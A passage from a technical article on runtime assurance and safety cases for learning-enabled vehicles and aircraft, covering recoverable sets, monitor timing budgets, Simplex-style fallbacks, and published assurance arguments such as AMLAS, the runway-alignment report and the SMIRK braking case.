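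Let C be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraint, and let φ(t; x) be the state that the system reaches after the fallback has run for t seconds from state x. The recoverable set is

S = { x : φ(t; x) is in C for every t ≥ 0 }

For a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, with a fallback that immediately brakes at rate a, S contains the states in which v² ≤ 2ad. At a speed of 25 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the obstacle has to be at least 62.5 metres away.

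A barrier function describes such a set by a number that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. Here the function is h = 2ad − v². Under suitable mathematical conditions, engineers only need to show that h does not decrease on the boundary while the fallback is in control. The distance falls at rate v, and if the brakes actually deliver a rate b, the speed falls at rate b. Therefore

dh/dt = −2av + 2vb = 2v(b − a)

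If b equals a, h stays at zero and the car stops just short of the obstacle. If the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed, h becomes negative and the car hits the obstacle. The guarantee therefore depends on the braking figure, which needs its own evidence from wet roads and worn tyres.

Reachability analysis instead calculates every state the system could reach within a given time. Suppose the switch in this car runs every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. Within 0.2 seconds, the car could cover 5.1 metres and reach 25.6 metres per second, from which it needs 65.5 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act when the obstacle is about 70.6 metres away, some 8 metres earlier than braking alone would require, to allow for whatever the learned controller might do in those 0.2 seconds.

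Engineers usually can't calculate the exact recoverable set of a complicated vehicle, so they use a smaller set that provably lies inside it. This is safe, but the fallback takes over more often than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the vehicle simulates its fallback from the current state and checks that this would bring it to a "backup set" of states known to be safe, such as being stopped in a safe place. If conditions change, engineers need to update only the simulation's parameters. However, the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, and it tests only a finite number of moments.

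A vehicle that restricts its own domain needs this kind of updating. If its brakes weaken from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 104 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so a recoverable set computed during design for the stronger brakes would be wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a method that does part of the analysis during design and then constructs a recoverable region during operation to suit the context. The method can also switch between several verified fallbacks, which restricts the learned controller less. The system, built for path-following mobile robots, stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

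### The time budget

A car that continues at speed v reaches an obstacle at distance d after d/v seconds, but the fallback has to act before then, while the car can still stop. The time available is therefore

T = (d − v²/2a) / v

and the design has to satisfy

detection time + decision time + transition time ≤ T

A vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second would hit a stationary obstacle 75 metres ahead in 3 seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 62.5 metres to stop, so full braking must begin within 0.5 seconds. This limit is T, and detection and transition must both finish within it. Detection time includes the sensor's delay and the wait for the next check. Transition time lasts until the brakes reach full force.

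Suppose detection takes 0.15 seconds, the decision 0.05 and the transition 0.2. The total is 0.4 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds under the budget. If the engineers then reduce false alarms by requiring three bad readings in a row, taken 0.1 seconds apart, they add 0.2 seconds and exceed the budget. They could allow for the extra delay by lowering the top speed, since a car at 22.1 metres per second has about 1.2 seconds under the same conditions. Because reducing false alarms can add delay, a monitor's error rates and delay have to be judged together.

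### How long the car in fog exceeds its limit

The same delays determine how long an excursion lasts. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 25 metres per second when fog cuts its detection range from 75 to 60 metres and its speed limit drops to 22.1. If the system needs t seconds to detect the change and start braking, and then brakes at rate a, the car exceeds its limit for

t + (25 − 22.1)/a seconds

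| Delay before braking | Braking at 1 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.4 s | 1.5 s | 1.1 s |
| 2 s | 4.9 s | 3.0 s | 2.6 s |

With braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car travels about 35 metres while above its speed limit if the delay is 0.5 seconds, and about 73 metres if the delay is 2 seconds. Faster detection helps more here than harder braking. Cutting the delay from 2 seconds to 0.5 shortens the time above the limit by 1.5 seconds, whereas raising the braking rate from 3 to 5 metres per second squared shortens it by only 0.4 seconds and gives the driver behind less time to react.

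A car can leave its restricted domain and still be within its recoverable set. If the designer calculates the restricted domain assuming only moderate braking, the car can still avoid a crash by braking harder, as in the earlier example of the stalled lorry, provided the road is dry enough.

### The 2020 taxiing demonstration

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Simplex-style design for an aircraft that taxis by camera. Collins Aerospace and its partners built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimated the centreline's position to guide the steering. The surrounding system had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily, and used four monitors to help do this.

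| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time | Preferred estimate of cross-track error |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by its edges and pattern | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When the other two are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | Helps the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or stop |

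Drift is a good reason for this order. A sideways velocity error of 0.05 metres per second adds 1.5 metres of position error in 30 seconds. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared adds 4.5 metres in the same time, because it accumulates first into velocity and then into position.

A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The manager bases its command on both the aircraft's present position and where it would come to rest. For example, an aircraft at 25 knots that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 41 metres to stop. If it holds a heading 3 degrees off the centreline, it stops 2.2 metres to the side, outside a 2-metre limit even if it started on the line. At half the speed, it would drift only 0.5 metres. Slowing down therefore keeps a safe stop possible. Cofer notes that it also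 gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor's uncertainty time to fall.

The team deliberately trained the network badly to simulate a defect. One version was trained only on morning images and tested taxiing the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The monitoring system intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides report individual runs but no failure rates, so the demonstration is evidence that the mechanism works against this kind of defect, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism would miss one.

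The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software is correct. These proofs cover the choice of command for given position estimates, so the accuracy of the estimates and the braking data needs separate evidence. The computer-vision monitor may fail in the same glare as the network, but the GPS and inertial monitors don't depend on images. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS can provide an independent position and the fallback only has to brake.

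*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (DARPA, 2020) describes related tests of a small aircraft on the ground. Teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on the aircraft, which steered around an obstacle and stopped when its camera feed was noisy or obscured. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the research, said that important work remained before the technologies could be deployed.

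### ScenicProver: a probability for the whole chain

The proof in SOTER assumes that the state estimate is accurate. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole chain from sensors to brakes works. The tool divides a system into components and gives each a contract stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a machine-checked proof, a set of simulations, or an assumption with a stated probability.

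In their first example, an emergency braking system measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three. A simple filter overrides the normal controller and brakes fully if the distance is too short. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough and the laser's if there is no rain or snow in the air, but the camera has no such guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate even if the camera is badly wrong, because the median always lies between the radar and laser readings or equals one of them.

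Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could devote all their simulation time to the other 65%. If the distance is accurate with probability p in those situations, it is accurate overall with probability 0.35 + 0.65p. After eight hours, the tool had established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% at the same confidence from testing the whole system without the manufacturers' guarantees. For a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind, the lower bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, which roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate.

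Vin and colleagues combine components by adding their possible failure rates, so the result holds even if the failures share a cause. This is more cautious than multiplying success probabilities. However, the tool assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and one faulty test rig used for both the sensors and the brakes would break that assumption. The guarantee also relies on the manufacturers' figures, an assumed 99% chance that full braking slows the car as expected, and the accuracy of the simulator, since the researchers leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. A bound of 94.59% would still permit about one failure in 18 situations, so the example is stronger evidence for the method than for this braking system.

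Writing the proofs may soon take less time than the rest of the work. The researchers wrote the braking system's proofs by hand, which took significant time, but Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verified both sets, so nobody had to trust the AI's reasoning.

### Commands that are safe now but spoil the trip

A car can avoid every collision and still enter a closed area or run out of fuel before its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts the car's state and its progress several steps ahead. The monitor rejects a command if any predicted step breaks a driving-safety limit or makes the trip impossible to complete. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

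One study tested six methods in a simple driving simulator, with 108 runs each, while a faulty planner skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted the fuel budget. A new monitor raised the share of successful trips from 0.44 with no protection to 0.73. A Simplex design that checked only driving safety stayed at 0.44 because it had no information about the trip. In a smaller trial with a learned driving policy, the success rate rose from 0.28 to 0.75, with 36 runs per method.

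Predicting further ahead helped up to a point. With a one-step prediction, the fallback activated about 17 times per run and 52% of trips succeeded. With four steps, it activated about 5 times and 72% succeeded, and longer predictions added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of good commands at one step, 8% at four, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This uneven pattern probably reflects a small number of runs.

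The guarantee depends on accurate predictions and a fallback that can recover, but the fallback often could not. It had activated in all 30 unsuccessful runs, 24 of which involved a driving-safety failure. Tsai and Hariri attribute the remaining failures mainly to the fallback's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic. The system therefore has the parts of a Simplex architecture but lacks the central proof that the fallback can keep the car safe from every state in which it takes over.

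### Controllers built on foundation models

Foundation models are large models, such as those that process both language and images, that developers adapt to many tasks. In their agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose separating a model's capability from its authority. The model may propose an action, but whether the action reaches the steering or brakes depends on a monitor and a verified fallback.

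The system can respond with different degrees of intervention. Shielding rejects or changes a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in charge, while switching hands all control to the fallback. Zheng and colleagues suggest shielding for local violations and switching when the assumptions behind the controller no longer hold. As uncertainty grows, the system could also tighten its operating conditions before either becomes necessary, which is similar to restricting its domain.

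The scheme proposed by Zheng and colleagues assumes that the monitor would have an accurate "symbolic world model", an explicit record of surrounding objects and the relations between them. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of this record, the monitor can wrongly treat the road as empty even if its logic is correct. They acknowledge this and want perception to output "unknown" when its own assumptions fail. An assurance case could then require the fallback to treat an unknown area as occupied, though this would reduce availability. The researchers also warn that calibrating a switching threshold through tests provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. Their agenda contains no experiments, so it is better evidence of what remains unsolved than of what such a system can achieve.

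### Hazards that the fallback creates

The simplest fallback for a car is to stop in its lane, but this can be the wrong choice in fog. Suppose a driver behind the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, can see 60 metres ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the car is standing still, the driver hits it at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). If the car is moving at 15 metres per second, the driver needs only 25 metres to match its speed. From that speed, the car can stop in 30 metres, well within the 60 metres of visibility. Driving on slowly to a place off the road is therefore safer than stopping at once, if the car's sensors still work well enough for it to steer. Needless stops also affect other people, as they did when robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's fog.

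Handing control to a person takes longer than handing it to software. If a driver needs 5 seconds to understand the situation and take over, a car at 25 metres per second travels 125 metres in that time, about twice the distance it can see in this fog. The person can't be the fallback for an obstacle that appears at 60 metres, so a machine has to keep the car safe until the person is ready. Fog that thickens gradually may leave time for an earlier warning, but a sudden sensor failure doesn't. Zheng and colleagues list "predictive handoff" among the topics that need research.

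The handover also has to allow for a person who never responds, like the unconscious F-16 pilot. An assurance case that relies on a driver should therefore include a claim about what the vehicle does if nobody takes over and how much time it has to do so.

### When there is no safe state nearby

An aircraft on final approach can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can use a safe circling pattern as its backup set. It can reach that pattern through a go-around, in which it abandons the landing and climbs away. But circling uses fuel, so it is safe only for a limited time. Their spacecraft example includes the remaining fuel in the system's state and requires that it never run out. An aircraft's recoverable set needs a similar condition.

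A go-around also needs height. For example, an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second on a 3-degree slope descends 3.7 metres each second. If it loses 15 metres during a go-around and must stay at least 10 metres above the ground, it must begin the go-around at 25 metres or higher. An alarm at 60 metres leaves about 10 seconds for detection, decision and transition. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* estimates uncertainty separately for each detected runway feature. These estimates could support such an alarm, but an alarm below 25 metres would come too late for this go-around to be safe.

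The aircraft then needs a different fallback for the remaining 7 seconds, such as completing the landing with its inertial sensors. The acceleration error that produced 4.5 metres of drift in 30 seconds produces only about 0.2 metres in 7 seconds, if the position and velocity were accurate at the start. A method that is too inaccurate for a long taxi may therefore be accurate enough to finish a landing. This fallback would not help if the camera system had already guided the aircraft towards the wrong runway.

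Choosing between such options is a separate task. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which one function assessed risks such as lost navigation, a lost control link or a nearby obstacle. An independent function ranked the responses and triggered one, either automatically or through the pilot. Cofer lists the decisions to abandon a landing or reject a take-off as further problems for the approach that worked for taxiing. In both, the assurance case has to show that at least one fallback can recover the aircraft at every height and speed. Where none can, it has to identify the gap, show how many seconds it lasts, and include an argument that a failure in that time is sufficiently unlikely.

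## Building the safety argument

A safety argument has to connect the pieces of evidence and state what each one assumes about the others. Otherwise, an assessor might receive a proof that a vehicle's switching logic is correct, test results for its neural network and error rates for its monitor, and still have no good reason to believe that the vehicle is safe. For example, the proof may assume accurate position estimates, while those estimates were tested only in daylight.

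### Six claims for a controller that restricts itself

The six claims in the table draw on published methods and on failures found in experiments, but no standard prescribes them in this form. They apply to an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi and slows down or stops when conditions fall outside its restricted domain. The figures are invented. The top claim is that the aircraft is acceptably safe throughout its taxi runs, including while it restricts itself.

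| Claim | Supporting evidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety inside: while every limit holds, true cross-track error stays under 2 metres | Taxi runs with an independent measurement of position | A run that reaches 2 metres although every limit holds |
| Coverage: the evidence represents every condition that the domain permits | Test counts and results for each combination of conditions, and an expert search for missing variables | A permitted condition, such as a wet runway at dusk, that nobody tested or in which errors are much larger |
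| Detection: the monitor raises an alarm within 1 second of any excursion | Tests with fog, glare and deliberate sensor faults, timed by separate instruments | An excursion that lasts more than 1 second without an alarm |
| Fallback: after any alarm, the aircraft slows or stops without leaving the runway | A proof of the switching logic, and braking tests on wet and dry surfaces | A stop that ends off the runway |
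| Side effects: the restriction removes more risk than it creates elsewhere | Traffic simulations, and records of what happened around each stop | More near-collisions per 1,000 runs with the restriction than without it |
| Shared failures: the calculated risk includes causes that disable the network and the monitor together | Tests that degrade each shared sensor, power supply or data source | A fault that causes both a wrong output and a missed alarm more often than the case assumes |

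At any moment, the aircraft is inside its restricted domain, outside it without an alarm, or responding to an alarm. The claims about safety inside the domain, detection and fallback cover these three situations, respectively. Coverage needs its own claim because a network can pass every test when the tests cover only half of its domain. Side effects also need their own claim because the aircraft's log may show a perfect stop even if the stop blocked a runway that another aircraft was about to use.

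A change that makes one claim easier to support can make another harder. Suppose the aircraft leaves its restricted domain in 1 of every 100 runs and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these excursions, or one in every 10,000 runs. If the designer narrows the domain to avoid poorly tested conditions, excursions might occur in 10 of every 100 runs, and the same monitor would miss one in every 1,000 runs. Many of the missed excursions would be less dangerous, since the aircraft would only just have crossed a stricter limit, but the aircraft would also stop ten times as often. An engineer who narrows the domain to fix a gap in coverage therefore has to re-examine detection and side effects.

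The step from the six claims to the top claim needs support too. A burst tyre, poor maintenance or a cyberattack could make the aircraft unsafe even if all six claims are true. A complete case would need further claims about these hazards, and conventional safety engineering already has methods for most of them.

### AMLAS and the learned component

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, helps engineers support the claims about coverage and about safety inside the domain. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes its six stages, which run in parallel with the development of the learned component. In each stage, engineers produce part of the argument by filling in a pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system.

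*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a network that detects stop signs for an automated car. The table shows the first five stages.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Assign safety requirements to the component | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
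| Requirements | Translate these into measures that suit a trained model | Score at least 0.90 for mean average precision, in all listed weather and light |
| Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Include only signs found on UK roads |
| Learning | Train candidate models and select one | Choose the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| Verification | Test the selected model independently on new data | Add fog combined with partly hidden signs in low light |

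In the final stage, deployment, the engineers check that the component still meets its safety requirements as part of the vehicle.

Translating a requirement can change its meaning. The scoping stage sets separate limits on missed signs, false signs and position errors, with position errors limited to 1.2 metres. The requirements stage replaces all three with mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. A model could place its boxes more accurately, miss more signs and still get the same score. Paterson and colleagues therefore require evidence that a model that scores 0.90 also meets the original limits.

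Those limits may depend on the rest of the car. The limit for false stop signs is 1% of frames. At 25 frames per second, that could mean a false detection every 4 seconds, so the car can't brake for each one. If the car waits for three detections in a row, and errors in successive frames are independent, the rate falls to one in a million frames, or about one in 11 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so the real rate could be much higher.

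The number of images needed for coverage grows quickly with the number of conditions. The stop-sign example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data requirement calls for samples of every viable one. At 100 images per combination, that would be up to 172,800 images of stop signs alone. In the example, the engineers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The safety case must then include evidence that the synthetic rain affects the network as real rain does.

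AMLAS can also supply a limit for the vehicle to enforce. Paterson and colleagues describe a test that adds artificial fog until the network no longer meets its requirement, which happens at a level of 0.5 in their illustrative graph. They argue that the network is robust enough if normal operation never reaches that level. A self-restricting car could instead use the result to leave the domain before the fog reaches 0.5. Engineers would first have to convert this level into visibility in metres, because the scale describes changes to an image, which a visibility sensor can't measure.

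AMLAS assumes that earlier safety work identified the right requirements for the component, so even a perfect AMLAS argument can support the wrong requirement. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. *AMLAS-RL* adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) demonstrates AMLAS-RL on a delivery vehicle that learns to reach a goal.

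In reinforcement learning, the data stage and the learning stage overlap. Engineers write the reward during the learning stage, but the reward influences which situations the vehicle explores and therefore which data it learns from. For example, a large penalty for approaching obstacles might leave the vehicle with little experience near them. A fixed list of training conditions would not reveal this gap, so the coverage claim would need a record of where the vehicle went during training. The researchers plan to study this overlap with a physical robot that trains in simulation first.

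### The argument for the whole system

A detector that meets every AMLAS requirement can still be part of an unsafe car, for instance if the brakes respond too slowly. The York researchers therefore also developed a method for the whole system, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). It covers the operating context, hazardous scenarios, the design and its failures. The claims about detection and fallback belong in SACE's stage on operation outside the defined context. AMLAS covers each learned component within the larger argument.

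Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, covering requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, learned sensors and later changes to the system. The templates use a notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence, in which an engineer can only split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent claim, make it more precise, calculate a value or attach evidence.

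In these templates, every step has a "side claim" that justifies it. In the earlier diagram for the taxiing aircraft, only an arrow represented the assumption that a 2-metre limit keeps the aircraft on the runway. With these templates, an author would have to state that assumption as a side claim and support it. In basic GSN, an author can attach a justification to a step but doesn't have to.

The monitor template divides monitoring among an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, and requires a side claim that the combination is adequate. This suits a self-restricting vehicle because fog, a failed sensor and an implausible steering command may need different monitors. The side claim is a natural place to address shared failures, such as a dirty lens that disables two of the guards.

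Another template is for replacing a property with a list of requirements. Engineers usually replace "the monitor is reliable" with "the monitor meets its requirements". Bloomfield and colleagues allow this only with a side claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. A fog monitor could meet every visibility requirement and still be unreliable if no requirement covered smoke.

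Templates save work, but an engineer can copy an argument into a system for which it is wrong. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriate reuse can be dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues present their templates as scaffolding for the user's own reasoning. This caution is justified because a diagram with every blank filled in can look finished even when nobody has questioned its structure.

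### Three runway cameras and three properties

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply a different form of argument to an aircraft much like the one in the six claims. Their report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway centreline after touchdown. They assume the system requires level A design assurance, the most demanding level in aviation, because its failure could be catastrophic. The researchers work for GE companies, and although the FAA published the report in July 2026, it is not FAA policy.

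The system has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a separate perception unit, in which an input filter blocks images unlike the training data and a neural network estimates cross-track position and heading angle. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. One version lets a pilot override the autopilot, and another allows no override.

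Paul and colleagues identify failures at several levels. The aircraft can lose its lateral steering or steer incorrectly. As a group, the perception units can supply no data or misleading data. Inside a unit, the network can give a wrong estimate because of ordinary disturbances such as noise or tilt. The filter can also reject an unfamiliar image, which leaves the network with no output.

Each filter can prevent a misleading estimate, but if fog makes all three reject their images at once, the aircraft has no lateral data. Paul and colleagues classify both the misleading estimate and the loss of data as catastrophic. An assurance case for this system therefore cannot count every rejected image as a safe outcome, and must show how the aircraft stays on the runway without its cameras.

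#### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The argument rests on three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards don't suit.

- Intent means that the requirements correctly and completely express what the system should do.
- Correctness means that the implementation meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
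- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact.

For a neural network, Intent also concerns the training data, because the network learns its detailed behaviour from them. Paul and colleagues require these data to suit the foreseeable operating conditions. Correctness depends on a separate set of "qualification" data, which the developers must not use. Keeping the sets separate stops a team from tuning the network to the final test, but can't reveal a condition missing from both.

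Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because engineers can't trace parts of a network to requirements as they can with conventional code. Paul and colleagues therefore argue for it indirectly. Engineers list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then write requirements that mitigate each one, either in the component or in the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and the mitigations are sufficient, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable outcome.

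The argument is valid, but it depends on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for systems in real environments. They also expect the network to encounter ordinary inputs outside its training data and get some of them wrong, so they allow other equipment to catch the errors. Innocuity for the network therefore depends on the claims about detection and fallback for the aircraft.

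#### What the sample requirements leave open

One sample requirement is that the flight management system shall announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. The protection this gives depends on the length of a cycle. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second with a heading error of 3 degrees drifts sideways at about 1.6 metres per second. At 10 cycles per second, it drifts about 1.6 metres before the announcement. At one cycle per second, the rate at which researchers recorded the training images, it drifts about 16 metres, which is enough to leave many runways.

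The check also detects a problem only when the three networks' estimates disagree, so if darkness or a worn centreline misleads all three in the same way, the system announces nothing. The version without a pilot would need a further requirement specifying what the aircraft does after an announcement.

The Intent argument would expose further gaps. The sample requirement for the perception units mentions only the angle between the aircraft and the runway, although the flight management system also needs the cross-track position. The requirement also applies "during approach and landing", whereas the simulated aircraft in the dataset moves along the runway. Paul and colleagues offer the requirements as examples, so these gaps are not defects in a real product, but they show why an assessor should compare the wording of each requirement with the data before looking at any test score.

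#### Which domain do the test results support?

Paul and colleagues used public flight-simulator images of one runway, taken from a camera on the right wing. Earlier researchers had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 pixels so that a verification tool could handle the network. Paul and colleagues compared networks that were each trained on one kind of lighting with a combined network trained on all four. The table shows the loss on test images, which is an average of the squared errors in the two outputs.

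| Lighting in the test | Combined network | Network trained only on that lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

Paul and colleagues choose the combined network because it works best across varied lighting, though they note that it performs much worse at night. They do not use the losses to set an operating domain, so the conclusions below are inferences from their figures.

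The results might support a claim about daylight, but not the same claim about day and night together. Averaged over all 26,396 test images, the loss is about 6.4. If a requirement allowed an average of 8, the network would pass, even though its loss at night is almost twice that. A single accuracy figure would hide this problem, so the coverage claim needs a result for each kind of lighting.

Even the daytime claim would need more evidence. The loss combines errors in position and angle, so it doesn't show how often the aircraft would be more than 2 metres from the centreline. The images also come from the right wing, while the proposed system has two other cameras with different views. At best, the results support a claim about average error by day, on one simulated runway, from one camera position.

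The input filter probably wouldn't exclude night images, because they would resemble the roughly one quarter of the combined network's training images that show night. A monitor that checks the time or measures ambient light could exclude night directly. More training images might not be enough to bring night back into the domain, because the network trained only on night images did even worse at night. The images may be too small, in which case engineers would need a different design.

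### SMIRK, a complete published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders seldom see in detail how evidence and argument fit together. But the developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, published the code, the data and the whole argument for its learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents, datasets and results it prescribes.

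The operating domain is deliberately small. The car drives on a straight rural road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor checks that part of the image, and a set of simple rules rejects physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

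The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images much better than unfamiliar ones, so it rejects an image when the copy differs greatly from the original. Borg and colleagues added it mainly to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as traffic cones. In their hazard analysis, they treat ghost braking as serious because the driver can't counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that the system misses.

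#### The test results

The team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes. It used different pedestrian figures for development, internal tests and final verification, and engineers who had not developed the network did the verification. The table shows the main results on 208,884 verification images. A box that overlaps the true one too little also counts as a "false detection".

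| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor fixed the network's excessive false detections but raised the share of missed pedestrians about eighteenfold. It removed 307 false detections within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses, or nine for every false detection removed. The trade-off is even worse than it looks, because roughly half of the network's false detections were children with badly placed boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

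The limit used in the last row doesn't match the written requirement. Under the requirement, in 99% of five-image sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. The network alone meets both limits. With the monitor, it meets only the 3% limit, so either the requirement or the conclusion needs correcting.

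#### A road worker whom the monitor rejects

About 92% of the additional misses also involve a single pedestrian, a male road worker, which the published averages do not show. The verification images show a businesswoman, a child and this road worker, so the results for male pedestrians describe only him. The network alone missed him in 54 images, and the network with the monitor missed him in 2,600. The development images showed people in casual and business clothes but no road worker, so the monitor probably treated his appearance as unfamiliar.

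All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If the three figures appear equally often at that distance, the monitor caused the system to miss the road worker in 8% to 9% of images, which is above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. Borg and colleagues don't report this rate, but it follows from their tables. They require the system to recognise pedestrians regardless of appearance, and conclude that it meets all its requirements.

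Once the monitor has rejected an object, the system keeps treating it as an anomaly whatever later images show, so a single wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The tests of the complete system included only four scenarios with the road worker and a slight variation of each. The car avoided him in the four main scenarios. If the fault affected one encounter in 12, eight tests would miss it about half the time.

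This example shows that rejecting an unfamiliar input is not always cautious. When SMIRK rejects an input, the car doesn't brake and leaves the decision to the driver. That may be reasonable for driver assistance if the driver is attentive. In a driverless car, the same rule would remove the last protection from anyone whose type of clothing was missing from the training data. A driverless car should slow down for an object it can't identify.

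#### Limits of the published case

The complete system avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 main pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a simple shape. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, which started at 16 metres per second, hit the pedestrian at 15.99. A second of moderate braking would have slowed the car by several metres per second, so a reviewer should ask why it barely slowed. The results show no delay between the radar report and the brake command, but that measure excludes any delay before the report or after the command.

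The monitor also enforces only part of the operating domain. When Borg and colleagues gave it whole images, it showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog but couldn't distinguish simple shapes from pedestrians. They then gave it only the area around each detected object, which made it better at rejecting shapes but meant that SMIRK would need another monitor to detect nightfall. They also switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable there.

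Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator offers little variety. Nothing appears beside the road unless a programmer puts it there, so the simulations contained very few of the bins, signs and animals that might confuse the network on a real road. All simulated pedestrians also have the same radar signature. The case is therefore weak evidence about real roads, but it is a useful example of the method, partly because outsiders can find its problems. Without the separate results for each group of pedestrians, nobody outside the project could have noticed the road worker.

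The project also suggests why such cases are rare. Industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The argument was long even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. A case for a car that restricts its own operating domain in a city would need the same kinds of evidence for many more conditions, and for every change from one set of limits to another.

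### How these arguments differ from those for conventional software

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why arguments for autonomous systems remain more uncertain than those for conventional safety-critical systems in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They propose extensions to the usual methods and expect that combining them may partly close the gaps. The published examples support this modest conclusion.

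For a learned component, data replace much of the written specification that a tester would normally use, so an omission in the data can affect both the network and its test. The SMIRK team avoided part of this problem by verifying the system with pedestrians who did not appear in the development images. The results for one of them, the road worker, were informative for that reason, although the overall average hid them.

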